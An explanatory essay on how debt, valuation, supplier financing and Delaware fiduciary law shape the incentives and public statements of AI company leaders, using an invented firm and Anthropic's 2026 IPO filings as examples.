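# Fiduciary duty, debt, valuation and the public statements of AI company leaders

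## How companies are financed and who holds their leaders to account

A company can raise money by selling shares, each of which is a part of its ownership, or by borrowing. The people who supply the money gain some power over the people who run the company. Shareholders can vote, and they can sue over breaches of certain legal duties. Lenders rely mostly on the terms of the loan contract. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) raise money in both ways. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, offered shares to the public at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It had already disclosed about $895.4 billion in committed spending (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

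Leaders of AI companies often speak publicly about how capable AI will become, how soon, and how dangerous it may be. Many of them own shares whose price depends partly on whether people believe what they say. Observers disagree about how much fiduciary duties, company debt and these shareholdings influence what the leaders do and say. Understanding that disagreement requires some terms from finance and company law.

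### Shares and debt in a small company

Larkfield is an invented company that sells AI translation software. Mara founded and runs it. She holds 600,000 of its one million shares, and a few early investors hold the rest. Together the shareholders put in $4 million. Larkfield then borrowed another $6 million for servers by selling bonds.

A bond is a tradable IOU. Larkfield promises its bondholders 8% interest, or $480,000 a year, and the return of their $6 million principal after five years. The bondholders are creditors, meaning that the company owes them money, as is a supplier waiting for Larkfield to pay a bill. Larkfield makes no such promise to shareholders and may pay them dividends out of its profits or nothing at all. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains in *What Are Corporate Bonds?* that bondholders receive only interest and principal,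 however high the share price climbs, but that the company must keep paying them even when it runs into difficulties.

Suppose the five years are up and Larkfield sells everything it has. Leaving interest aside, the money divides like this:

| The sale brings in | Bondholders receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 million | nothing |
| $6 million | $6 million | nothing |
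| $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| $30 million | $6 million | $24 million |

If a business is worth V and owes D, bondholders receive the smaller of V and D, and shareholders receive V − D or zero, whichever is larger. Suppose the business owes $6 million. If its value rises from $10 million to $30 million, the shareholders' part grows sixfold, from $4 million to $24 million, while the bondholders' part stays at $6 million. If its value instead falls from $10 million, shareholders bear the first $4 million of the loss. Bondholders bear any further loss, because the shareholders have nothing left in the company and creditors ordinarily cannot pursue them for more.

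In a real bankruptcy, more groups have claims on the company. *What Is Corporate Bankruptcy?*, from Fox Business, ranks secured creditors first, then bondholders, preferred shareholders and ordinary shareholders. Secured creditors hold a claim on a particular asset, such as the servers, and preferred shares carry a right to payment before ordinary ones. This ranking is a simplification, as the SEC notes that a company may also owe money to banks, suppliers, customers and pensioners, some of whom rank equally with certain bondholders or above them. A bankruptcy court has to sort out the competing claims, according to the SEC.

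A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than its assets are worth. One condition can hold without the other. For example, Larkfield might own $10 million of servers and still lack the cash for July's interest.

Lenders can act before that day because bond contracts usually contain covenants, promises that limit the borrower or let the lender act if a condition fails. Typical covenants cap further borrowing or require the company to keep certain financial ratios. If Larkfield has promised to hold at least $1 million in cash and its balance drops to $900,000, it may be in default, or in breach of the loan's terms, even though it has never missed a payment. A trustee acting for the bondholders can then pursue remedies, and loan contracts commonly let lenders demand immediate repayment. Creditors can therefore limit what Mara can do even though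 they have no vote at Larkfield.

They also watch its credit rating. S&P Global Ratings, in its *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024), defines a rating as an opinion about a borrower's ability and willingness to meet its obligations in full and on time. Ratings are usually letter grades such as AAA or BBB, and the SEC, in *The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, stresses that they come from third parties, not from the borrower or the regulator. A worse grade would not change the interest on Larkfield's existing fixed-rate bonds, but it would probably make the next loan more expensive, which matters to a company that must keep borrowing.

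### Directors, officers and votes

Owning Larkfield is different from running it. Many large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business under a board of directors, which the shareholders elect. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director without cause, but they generally need cause if directors serve staggered terms. Officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, run the company from day to day. The board or the company's bylaws determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve. An officer can also be a director, and chief executives often are.

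Mara formally answers to the board, which answers to the shareholders, but with 60% of the votes she can replace the directors who are supposed to supervise her. Under the Delaware Code's rules on transactions that involve a conflict of interest, she is a controlling shareholder because she holds a majority of the voting power. A shareholder can also qualify by having the right to choose a majority of the board, or by holding at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have power equivalent to a majority holder's. Mara might therefore still qualify if her share of the votes fell to 40% and she stayed on as chief executive.

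The board formally keeps its role even when one stockholder controls the company. The Delaware courts have described directors as the elected representatives of the stockholders, and hold that "director primacy remains the centerpiece of Delaware law" in such companies too. But no statute determines how much a director will resist a stockholder who can dismiss her.

A company can separate voting rights from economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public offering, describes some classes of share that carry votes and no economic rights, and another class that carries economic rights and, with narrow exceptions, no vote. Under such an arrangement, a founder can sell most of her financial stake and keep control of the company, while an outside investor can own a large part of the profits and have little say.

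Directors and officers owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. If Mara had Larkfield rent an office from her brother at twice the market rate, her loyalty to the company would be in question. Creditors are ordinarily owed no such duty and are protected by their contracts instead. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Even there, directors use their judgment to weigh these interests, whereas a borrower must repay a fixed sum on a fixed date.

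### How a few shares put a price on a whole company

Larkfield is private, meaning that its shares do not trade on an exchange. When it wants more shareholders' money it holds a private funding round, a negotiated sale of new shares to chosen investors. Say it sells 100,000 new shares at $50 each and takes in $5 million. There are now 1.1 million shares. Multiply all of them by $50 and the result is $55 million, Larkfield's valuation after the round. (Subtract the new $5 million and the valuation before it was $50 million. Both figures cover the shares alone; the bonds come on top.)

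Investors paid for only about 9% of the company. The $55 million valuation comes from multiplying the price they paid per share by the total number of shares. Mara's 600,000 shares are now worth $30 million on paper, and each $1 increase in the share price adds $600,000 to that. A small trade can also lower the valuation. If an early investor later sold 1,000 shares at $25, the same calculation would value the company at $27.5 million, even though only $25,000 had changed hands.

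The multiplication also assumes that all shares are alike, which is often untrue. The new investors might, for example, have bargained for preferred shares, with a right to take back their $5 million before other shareholders receive anything. If Larkfield then disappoints and a buyer pays $16 million for it, bondholders take $6 million, the new investors take their $5 million, and the remaining $5 million goes to the million older shares. Each new share brings in $50 and each old one $5, though the headline valuation counted them at the same price.

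In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (2020), Gornall and Strebulaev used the financial terms in legal filings to price each class of share separately at 135 private US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations were on average 48% above the fair value they estimated, and 14 companies' valuations were more than double it. The estimates depend on their model, and the sample predates the current boom in AI investment. But the overstatement has a general cause, which is that most of the companies had given their latest investors major protections that the older shares lacked.

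A company can also raise money before agreeing on a share price by issuing a convertible note, a debt that can turn into shares on agreed terms. The note usually converts at the next funding round, at a discount to that round's price, according to the *Angel Glossary*, a guide to early-stage investing. If someone had lent Larkfield $400,000 on such a note with a 20% discount, she could have converted it at $40 a share when others were paying $50, receiving 10,000 shares worth $500,000 at the round's price. If Larkfield had failed first, her claim would have ranked with those of the other creditors, ahead of every shareholder's. A noteholder therefore has a lender's protection and some of a shareholder's interest in good news.

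An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, normally followed by trading on an exchange. The company receives the money from any new shares it sells. Existing holders can also sell shares in the offering and receive the money from those, as Anthropic (2026) stated when it priced its IPO. The company must file a registration statement with the SEC and make the offer through a prospectus, the legal document for selling securities to the public. SEC clearance does not guarantee that the prospectus is accurate. The cover of Anthropic's preliminary prospectus carries a notice that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the document is accurate. Once trading begins, the share price used to calculate the company's valuation can change by the second, including in response to an interview.

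### The audiences for a leader's words

Mara tells an interviewer that within two years Larkfield's software will do most of the work that human translators do now. Investors take this to mean a larger market and may pay more for a share. Bondholders take it to mean that they are more likely to be repaid, and perhaps also that Larkfield plans to spend heavily on something whose profits they will not share. Customers may sign up early or start to worry about depending on one supplier. Larkfield's engineers, who are partly paid in shares, have a reason to stay, unless the prospect troubles them enough to leave. A regulator may conclude that the product needs rules. The statement also reaches the public, including the translators whose work the software would do.

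She cannot limit the remark to one audience, but she can vary her emphasis from one setting to another, and commentators look for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as familiar Anthropic themes repeated for investors, with only a brief mention of existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. This is one reader's interpretation of tone, and testing it would require comparing the filing with what the same people told other audiences at about the same time.

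### Three explanations for what leaders say

One explanation is that financial interest distorts what leaders say. Critics apply this even to warnings of catastrophe. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI and civilisational disaster win press coverage and impress investors. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that saying it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful.

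A rival explanation is that law and markets keep leaders' public statements roughly honest. Investors can sue over false claims, lenders can check the company's accounts, and a leader who exaggerates this year must raise money next year from people who remember the exaggeration.

Leaders may sincerely believe claims that also make their companies money. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that it helps sell the product, "intentional or not." He is probably right that a warning can be both. But because his claim about sales doesn't depend on intent, it gives little information about leaders' motives, and almost no evidence about what they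 privately think could disprove it.

The explanations do imply different timing. If financial interest distorts Mara's statements, they should grow bolder before a funding round or a sale of her own shares, and change when her stake changes. If she is sincere, she should have said much the same before she owned any shares, and her views should shift with the technical evidence. If law and markets discipline her, her claims should follow the facts regardless of her finances, and she should correct them promptly when they prove wrong.

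Another test is to compare a leader's public statements with private records such as emails, board minutes and testimony under oath. These should match if the leader is sincere, and large gaps would favour the financial explanation. A gap between a bold interview and a cautious prospectus is harder to interpret, because it would suggest that legal discipline restrains what the leader says in the prospectus but not elsewhere. Two of the explanations could then be true of the same person at the same time.

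Wrong forecasts are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they seem. If leaders are effectively held to account, their forecasts should err in both directions, and those caught in a falsehood should be penalized. Self-interest should bias forecasts toward whatever is profitable. Sincere belief could produce the same bias, because people who expect a great deal from AI are the ones who start AI companies, and investors choose to fund the most convinced among them. A run of overoptimistic predictions would therefore be evidence against strong accountability, but it wouldn't show that anyone was dishonest. Conduct that requires a sacrifice better distinguishes sincerity from self-interest. A leader who delays a profitable product because of a danger she has warned about gives evidence of belief that a speech cannot, provided she really loses something by the delay.

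The influence of money is hardest to detect when it shapes what a leader believes. Mara may come to believe what benefits her financially, and then her emails will match her interviews and she would pass any test of honesty. The remaining check is to compare her views with those she held before she had a stake, and with those of people who know the technology equally well but have no financial stake in it.

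## What filings and loan contracts show about AI companies' debts

Unlike Larkfield, which owed everything to its bondholders, real AI companies owe money in several ways, and how much pressure a debt puts on a company's leaders depends on the kind of debt. Besides borrowing, these companies sign leases, which are promises to pay rent on equipment or buildings for a set number of years. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent computing capacity in future years. It is binding, like a debt, but accountants often leave it off the balance sheet (the statement of what a company owns and owes) until the capacity arrives. Vendor financing is money that a supplier lends to or invests in its own customer.

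### Where the borrowed money sits

Companies that build data centers and special companies that investors set up to buy chips do much of the ordinary borrowing. AI developers mostly sign contracts instead. The Oracle and CoreWeave figures below are about a year older than the others.

| Who owes it | What it is | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Bonds and other borrowings | about $108 billion | November 2025 |
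| Oracle | Leases signed but not yet begun | about $248 billion | November 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Borrowings | almost $19 billion | September 2025 |
| Company leasing Google chips to Anthropic | Loans and notes | $34.5 billion | 2026 |
| Company leasing Broadcom chips to Anthropic | Committed financing | $63 billion | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure commitments | $900.9 billion | November 2026 |
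| Anthropic | Notes that Amazon holds | $6.2 billion principal | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Notes it may issue to Broadcom, none yet drawn | up to $42 billion | November 2026 |

The two leasing companies exist only to own chips. Each borrows money to buy them, rents them to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the rent. Anthropic owes the rent but did not take out the loans. In the first deal, Anthropic agreed to a five-year lease on Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*. Broadcom, which produces the chips with Google, supported $30 billion of that debt. It promised to cover the interest if Anthropic fell short, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*.

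While the parties were still negotiating, Semafor reported interest rates of 4.75–5% on the part of the debt with Broadcom's support and 8.75–9% on the part backed only by Anthropic's credit. The difference comes to about $40 million a year on $1 billion. Some of it probably reflects that lenders without Broadcom's support would be repaid after the others, so it overstates how much less lenders trusted Anthropic than Broadcom.

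In October 2026 Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced the larger deal, for Broadcom hardware that will start to arrive in 2027. Broadcom again backs the senior part of the debt, this time with "residual value support", which normally means a promise to cover the shortfall if the equipment is worth less than planned. If demand for AI computing collapses, Broadcom would therefore lose on both its sales and its guarantees.

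Oracle borrows in its own name. In late 2025 it reported $523 billion of contracted future revenue, roughly $300 billion of it from one agreement with OpenAI. That agreement runs for about five years, while Oracle's new data center leases run for fifteen to nineteen. If OpenAI slows down or doesn't renew, Oracle still owes its bondholders and landlords. S&P and Moody's then both rated Oracle two steps above "junk", the grades that many cautious investors avoid, and both had a negative outlook, which warns of a possible downgrade. Some bondholders have since sued Oracle over what it told them when they bought the bonds.

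In November 2026, OpenAI's stock market listing was delayed and it was still raising money privately, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Outsiders learn about a private company's obligations mainly from its executives and its suppliers' filings, and executives' totals can include plans as well as signed contracts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in November 2025 of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, the company was giving investors a target of about $600 billion in compute spending through 2030. The two totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a company can revise a spending target much more easily than a minimum payment set by a signed contract.

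CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, borrows against its chips and its customers' contracts. SpaceX, which owns the AI business SpaceXAI, depends on a rival developer, Anthropic, as a customer. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding it Up* that the yearly value of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue.

Balance sheets are a poor guide to how much the AI industry owes. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The bank warned that these commitments can act like debt.

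### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Each published total for Anthropic was higher than the last. In September, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) put it at $518 billion, most of which the company could not cancel. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the October registration statement. The November 2 amendment gave $895.4 billion and the final prospectus $900.9 billion. Not all of that rise is new spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic had left the total blank in October, so readers had to add up what they could find. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported another October figure, $417 billion, which covers only future leases.

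About $276 billion of the November 2 total consists of minimum payments to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion for Google up to 2033, $110.0 billion for Amazon up to 2036 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft up to 2033. Spread evenly over the contracts, these minimums come to about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also drop any part of the Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

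Developers sign such contracts mostly because flexible computing costs more, so keeping the option of slowing down means paying extra. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing on short-term terms, which it described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

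Fixed costs also magnify the effect of sales on profit. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue. Zinner notes that they fell to 55% of revenue in the same months of 2026 because sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity the company had booked in advance. But if third-quarter revenue, which was $16.96 billion, had been 20% lower with costs unchanged, the operating loss would have been almost $4 billion.

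### A high share price and an $80 billion loss

Anthropic's shares sold at $83 in its November 2026 listing, but valuations at that price differ depending on which shares are counted. *L'IPO d'Anthropic* (Souissi, 2026) multiplies the price by the 13.2 billion shares that existed after the offering and gets about $1.1 trillion. The more familiar figure of $1.5 trillion also includes shares that people have a right to receive later, such as through stock options. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.

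Anthropic's rising valuation had already increased its reported losses. Rijo reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on an operating loss of only $693 million. Nearly all the difference came from convertible notes. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon put $8.0 billion into such notes between 2023 and 2025. About $6.2 billion of them has not converted into shares, because conversion would have taken Amazon over a 12% cap on its ownership.

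Suppose Larkfield has issued a note that converts into 10,000 shares, and its share price rises from $50 to $100. The note's value rises from $500,000 to $1 million. If Larkfield carries the note at its current value, its debts grow by $500,000 and it must report a loss of the same size, even though it has paid nobody anything. Anthropic's notes work the same way. At the end of September the company valued them at $130.5 billion, about 21 times their $6.2 billion principal, and its charge for the first nine months of the year was $94.3 billion.

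Mowshowitz dismisses the loss as a result of the stock going up, and describes the notes as already converted in practice. He is right about the cash, since by his count Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half. But an unconverted note is still legally a debt. When it matures, Anthropic can repay the principal in cash, or Amazon can choose to deduct it from what it owes Anthropic under other contracts. $6.2 billion is manageable for a company this rich, so the headline loss is poor evidence that creditors are putting pressure on its leaders.

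The notes are better evidence of how uncertain the valuation was. Amazon carried the same notes at $146.2 billion on the same date. Cape Fear Advisors expected some difference because the two companies measure from different positions, but it found no explanation for a difference as large as $15.7 billion.

### Broadcom's notes in place of rent

The most unusual loan in Anthropic's filing is an agreement with Broadcom for up to $42 billion, effective from March 31, 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes its terms. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a quarterly fee. Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note for the fee instead of paying it in cash, but it can't draw money under the agreement to spend elsewhere. Broadcom adds the note's interest to the principal every quarter instead of collecting it in cash,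 so the interest compounds.

The annual rate is 9% on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. With quarterly additions, a note of size P at annual rate r grows after t years to P × (1 + r/4)^(4t). For a $1 billion note:

| Time since issue | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
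| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

The debt doubles in a little under eight years at 9% and in about five and a half years at 13%. A tenant who deferred $1 billion of rent every quarter for five years at 9% would owe $24.9 billion right after the twentieth note, of which $20 billion would be rent and $4.9 billion interest.

In the short run, this eases the pressure on Anthropic because it can turn rent into debt, so a bad quarter need not lead to a missed payment. Later, it must repay a larger sum or refinance it, and lenders will look at its growth before they agree. A company is most likely to breach a contract when business is already going badly, so the higher rate would raise Anthropic's interest costs at a difficult time. The 9% rate is about what outside lenders were discussing for debt that rested on Anthropic's credit alone, so Broadcom is offering extra time to pay rather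 than a discounted rate.

Broadcom gains more from these loans than an ordinary bank would, because each note lets a customer keep using hardware that it might otherwise have to give up. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

### Funding that depends on growth

Google's financing depends more directly on Anthropic's revenue. In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting shares and to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic asked for it before the end of 2030. According to Zinner, some of the conditions on the additional money concern Anthropic's compute agreements with other companies, and others set targets for its revenue over the preceding twelve months. Google can defer the money tied to those targets if Anthropic misses them. Google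 later bought another $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, which cut the amount still available to $10 billion.

One weak quarter lowers a company's twelve-month revenue total for a year. Suppose a loan's twelve-month target is $80 billion (an invented number) and the last four quarters brought in $18, $20, $22 and $24 billion. The total is $84 billion, so the money is available. If the company had held back a new model in the last quarter because of a safety problem, and revenue had been only $18 billion, the total would have been $78 billion, which is below the target. The weak quarter would stay in the total for another three quarters, even if the company released the model a week later.

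The practical effect depends on how high the targets are. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them, and its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it was a year earlier. A company growing at that rate could delay a product for months and still meet a low target. If the targets rise steeply, the same delay could cost it billions in funding.

Amazon agreed in April to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each released when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity rather than sales. Slowing chip purchases could therefore stop the money, but holding a model back from customers would not obviously do so, since Anthropic could keep installing chips and use them for research.

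Broadcom told the SEC that Anthropic's use of a large block of new capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. That condition can protect Anthropic from paying for chips it cannot afford, but weak sales could then leave it with less computing power than its competitors.

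If Anthropic delayed an important model by six months, it would still owe the three cloud providers minimum payments of roughly $17 billion for that period. Google might hold back funding, though Amazon probably would not. Any rent that Anthropic had converted into Broadcom notes would keep growing. None of these contracts forbids the delay, and the main cost would probably be lost sales, which a company without debts would also suffer.

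### Suppliers who are also shareholders

When Anthropic listed, it sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC (Anthropic 2026). All seven make or supply AI chips, memory or computing. Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports both higher sales and a gain on its shares in the customer. Souissi compares the two flows of money.

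| Supplier | Shares bought in 2026 | Anthropic's commitments to it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $20.0 billion | at least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $5.0 billion | at least $110.0 billion |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | more than $20 billion (estimate) |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | $161.2 billion |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | at least $47.2 billion |

NVIDIA bought $10 billion of shares and earns from Anthropic indirectly, through the companies that buy its chips and rent them out.

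Even if Anthropic uses all the undrawn facilities, most of the money it must spend with Google and Broadcom has to come from customers or other investors rather than from the suppliers themselves. Google's share purchases in 2026 equal about a sixth of what Anthropic must spend with Google, and Broadcom's equal under 1% of what it must spend with Broadcom. The suppliers' investment covers a larger share of the spending at the start, because the investment arrives now and the spending is spread over a decade.

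The bigger effect may be on suppliers' incentives. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon carried its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with it. When a customer is in difficulty, a supplier normally cares most about getting paid. Amazon has more at stake in Anthropic's valuation than in its bills, so it has its own reason to want investors to believe in fast progress. But it has little say over how Anthropic is run, because the strategic investors' shares carry almost no votes.

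### What the published contracts leave out

US rules let a company redact contract terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Rijo lists what was redacted from Anthropic's exhibits: the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity units tied to Amazon's, and several prices at which debt converts into shares. These numbers matter most for judging whether the contracts penalize caution. The public can see that a revenue target exists but not whether Anthropic exceeds it by 5% or by 500%. Commercial secrecy is enough to explain the omissions, since rivals and other suppliers would want to know the prices.

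Suppliers' filings fill some of the gaps. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of the companies it deals with and counted eighteen relationships, only four of which were named in both sets of filings. The size of the contract relative to the supplier's revenue explains part of the pattern. Akamai, whose Anthropic contract is worth about 39% of its revenue each year, names Anthropic, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, at about 4%, refers to "a private company". SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus and then called it "Customer B" in a quarterly report. A reported $6.8 billion deal between CoreWeave and Anthropic appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings, according to the firm.

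Anthropic's list of related parties also omits Google and Amazon, because it defines principal holders by voting shares and both companies hold non-voting shares. Anthropic describes its dealings with them elsewhere in the prospectus, but an investor who read only the section on related parties would miss Anthropic's largest relationships.

### Cash and the right to cancel

A good reply to all this is that Anthropic has plenty of money. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. Sean compares the total of $146.7 billion with the $69.8 billion then due over the next twelve months. The public offering and the private sale of shares later brought in about $117 billion after fees, by Souissi's figures. Adding that to the September cash and investments gives about $249 billion,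 or three and a half times the $70.7 billion that the final prospectus shows as due within a year. A company in that position can afford to postpone a product, so its leaders could not convincingly cite the next payment to a supplier as a reason not to.

About $186 billion of the $900.9 billion in commitments depends on conditions or can be cancelled. The contracts with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, but Zinner notes that either side can end them on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

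The reply is much stronger for the next year than for the next ten. Even without the $186 billion, and with all of the $249 billion spent on computing, Anthropic would still have to find about $466 billion. On top of that, it expects to pay roughly $150–175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount. It can meet those bills only by growing a great deal, selling more shares or borrowing. Its leaders therefore have room to delay one model, but much less to decide that Anthropic should be a smaller company.

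Oracle had far more debt than cash in late 2025 and relied on one customer for more than half of its contracted revenue, so the reply is weak in Oracle's case. Cancellation rights can also hurt the customer. SpaceXAI can take its chips back on the same 90 days' notice, and Anthropic would then have to replace them quickly, on the expensive terms that helped push it into a loss in the third quarter.

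## What statutes and courts say leaders owe to shareholders and creditors

None of the contracts in Anthropic's filings forbids its leaders to delay a model. Company law rarely prevents such a decision either, although many people believe that it does by requiring directors to maximize profit. Delaware's courts hold that the directors of an ordinary corporation must try to increase its value for shareholders, but they leave directors so much freedom over how and when to do it that shareholders rarely win a case about a business decision.

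### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors and officers owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention before they decide. A Larkfield director who votes for a $5 million server contract without reading it may breach this duty. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own or a friend's.

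Most disputes about these duties go to Delaware's Court of Chancery. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024), one of its judges, distinguishes what directors ought to do from the test a court applies when somebody sues them. The usual test is the business judgment rule. If directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision, the court presumes that they did their duty. It then lets the decision stand unless the decision was irrational, even if the company lost a great deal of money as a result.

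Courts apply a much harsher test, called entire fairness, to many decisions that involve a conflict of interest. The defendants must then prove that both the price and the process were fair. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) that such cases often survive an early motion to dismiss, which exposes the defendants to more expense and perhaps a trial. Much of the argument in these lawsuits is therefore about which test applies.

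Careless directors seldom pay damages. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for selling a company too hastily. The state legislature responded by letting corporations adopt charter clauses that excuse directors from damages for a breach of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Directors also cannot knowingly break the law for profit. Laster flatly rejects the argument, made by some economists, that a legal penalty is a price a company should pay whenever the violation earns more. A board that ignored a binding safety rule because the fine was cheaper than compliance would be disloyal to the company.

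The duty of loyalty requires directors to make an honest effort to monitor serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. By the same logic, an AI company's directors would have a legal reason to ask about dangerous models.

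### Whether directors must maximize profit

The most famous authority for the popular claim that companies must put shareholders' profit first is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision. Henry Ford controlled the company and had stopped its special dividends, although it had plenty of cash. He said he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and that directors can choose how to pursue that purpose but cannot replace it. It ordered the company to pay shareholders about $19 million, but it refused to stop Ford from building new factories, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

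Delaware's Court of Chancery took a similar view in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The founders of craigslist, a website for mostly free classified advertisements, wanted to preserve its culture of public service even after their deaths. They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would have diluted the holding of any shareholder who bought too many shares, and aimed it at eBay, which owned about 28%. The court struck the plan down, though it did not order craigslist to start charging for its free advertisements. The founders had openly defended the plan as a way to protect something other than shareholders' financial interests, and the court held that a for-profit corporation could not use its powers against a shareholder for that purpose.

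*In re Trados* (2013) concerned which shareholders' interests a board should put first. Trados, a translation software company, was sold for $60 million. Its managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan and the preferred shareholders took the rest, leaving nothing for the ordinary shareholders. Laster, who also decided this case, held that the board should have put the ordinary shareholders' interests ahead of the preferred shareholders' special contractual rights. Most of the directors had conflicts of interest and had handled the sale badly. They still won because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale, so zero was a fair price.

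These cases establish that shareholder value is the goal. But Laster concludes from *Trados* and other decisions that this means long-term value, because shareholders' money normally stays in a company that has no end date. Directors can consider the interests of employees, customers and society when doing so serves that goal. In *McRitchie* he writes that a company whose harm to the wider economy makes it a pariah will not create lasting value for its shareholders. A board can nearly always give a reason of this kind for turning down a profit, and under the business judgment rule a court will not ask whether it was the best reason.

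Directors have much less freedom once they decide to sell the company for cash. In *Revlon* (1986), the cosmetics company's board favored a bidder who had promised to support the price of notes Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was disloyal to shareholders. Good relations with lenders might have helped Revlon if it had stayed independent, but its shareholders were about to be bought out, so only the price mattered to them. By the same logic, the board of an ordinary AI company probably could not accept a lower cash bid just because it trusted the bidder more with dangerous technology.

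These duties do not require optimism. Because chief executives have no duty to raise the share price this quarter, they do not breach one by staying silent about when AI will surpass humans or by saying that it is decades away. Leaders who do speak to shareholders must not mislead them, and fiduciary duty is a poor excuse for exaggeration.

### Shareholders who own a piece of everything

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that the company's directors had misunderstood whom they worked for. Directors owe duties to stockholders, and sensible stockholders spread their money across many companies. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and many of them have a legal duty to diversify. Diversified investors' returns depend mostly on the economy as a whole. McRitchie concluded that directors who enrich Meta by damaging the economy make their own shareholders poorer.

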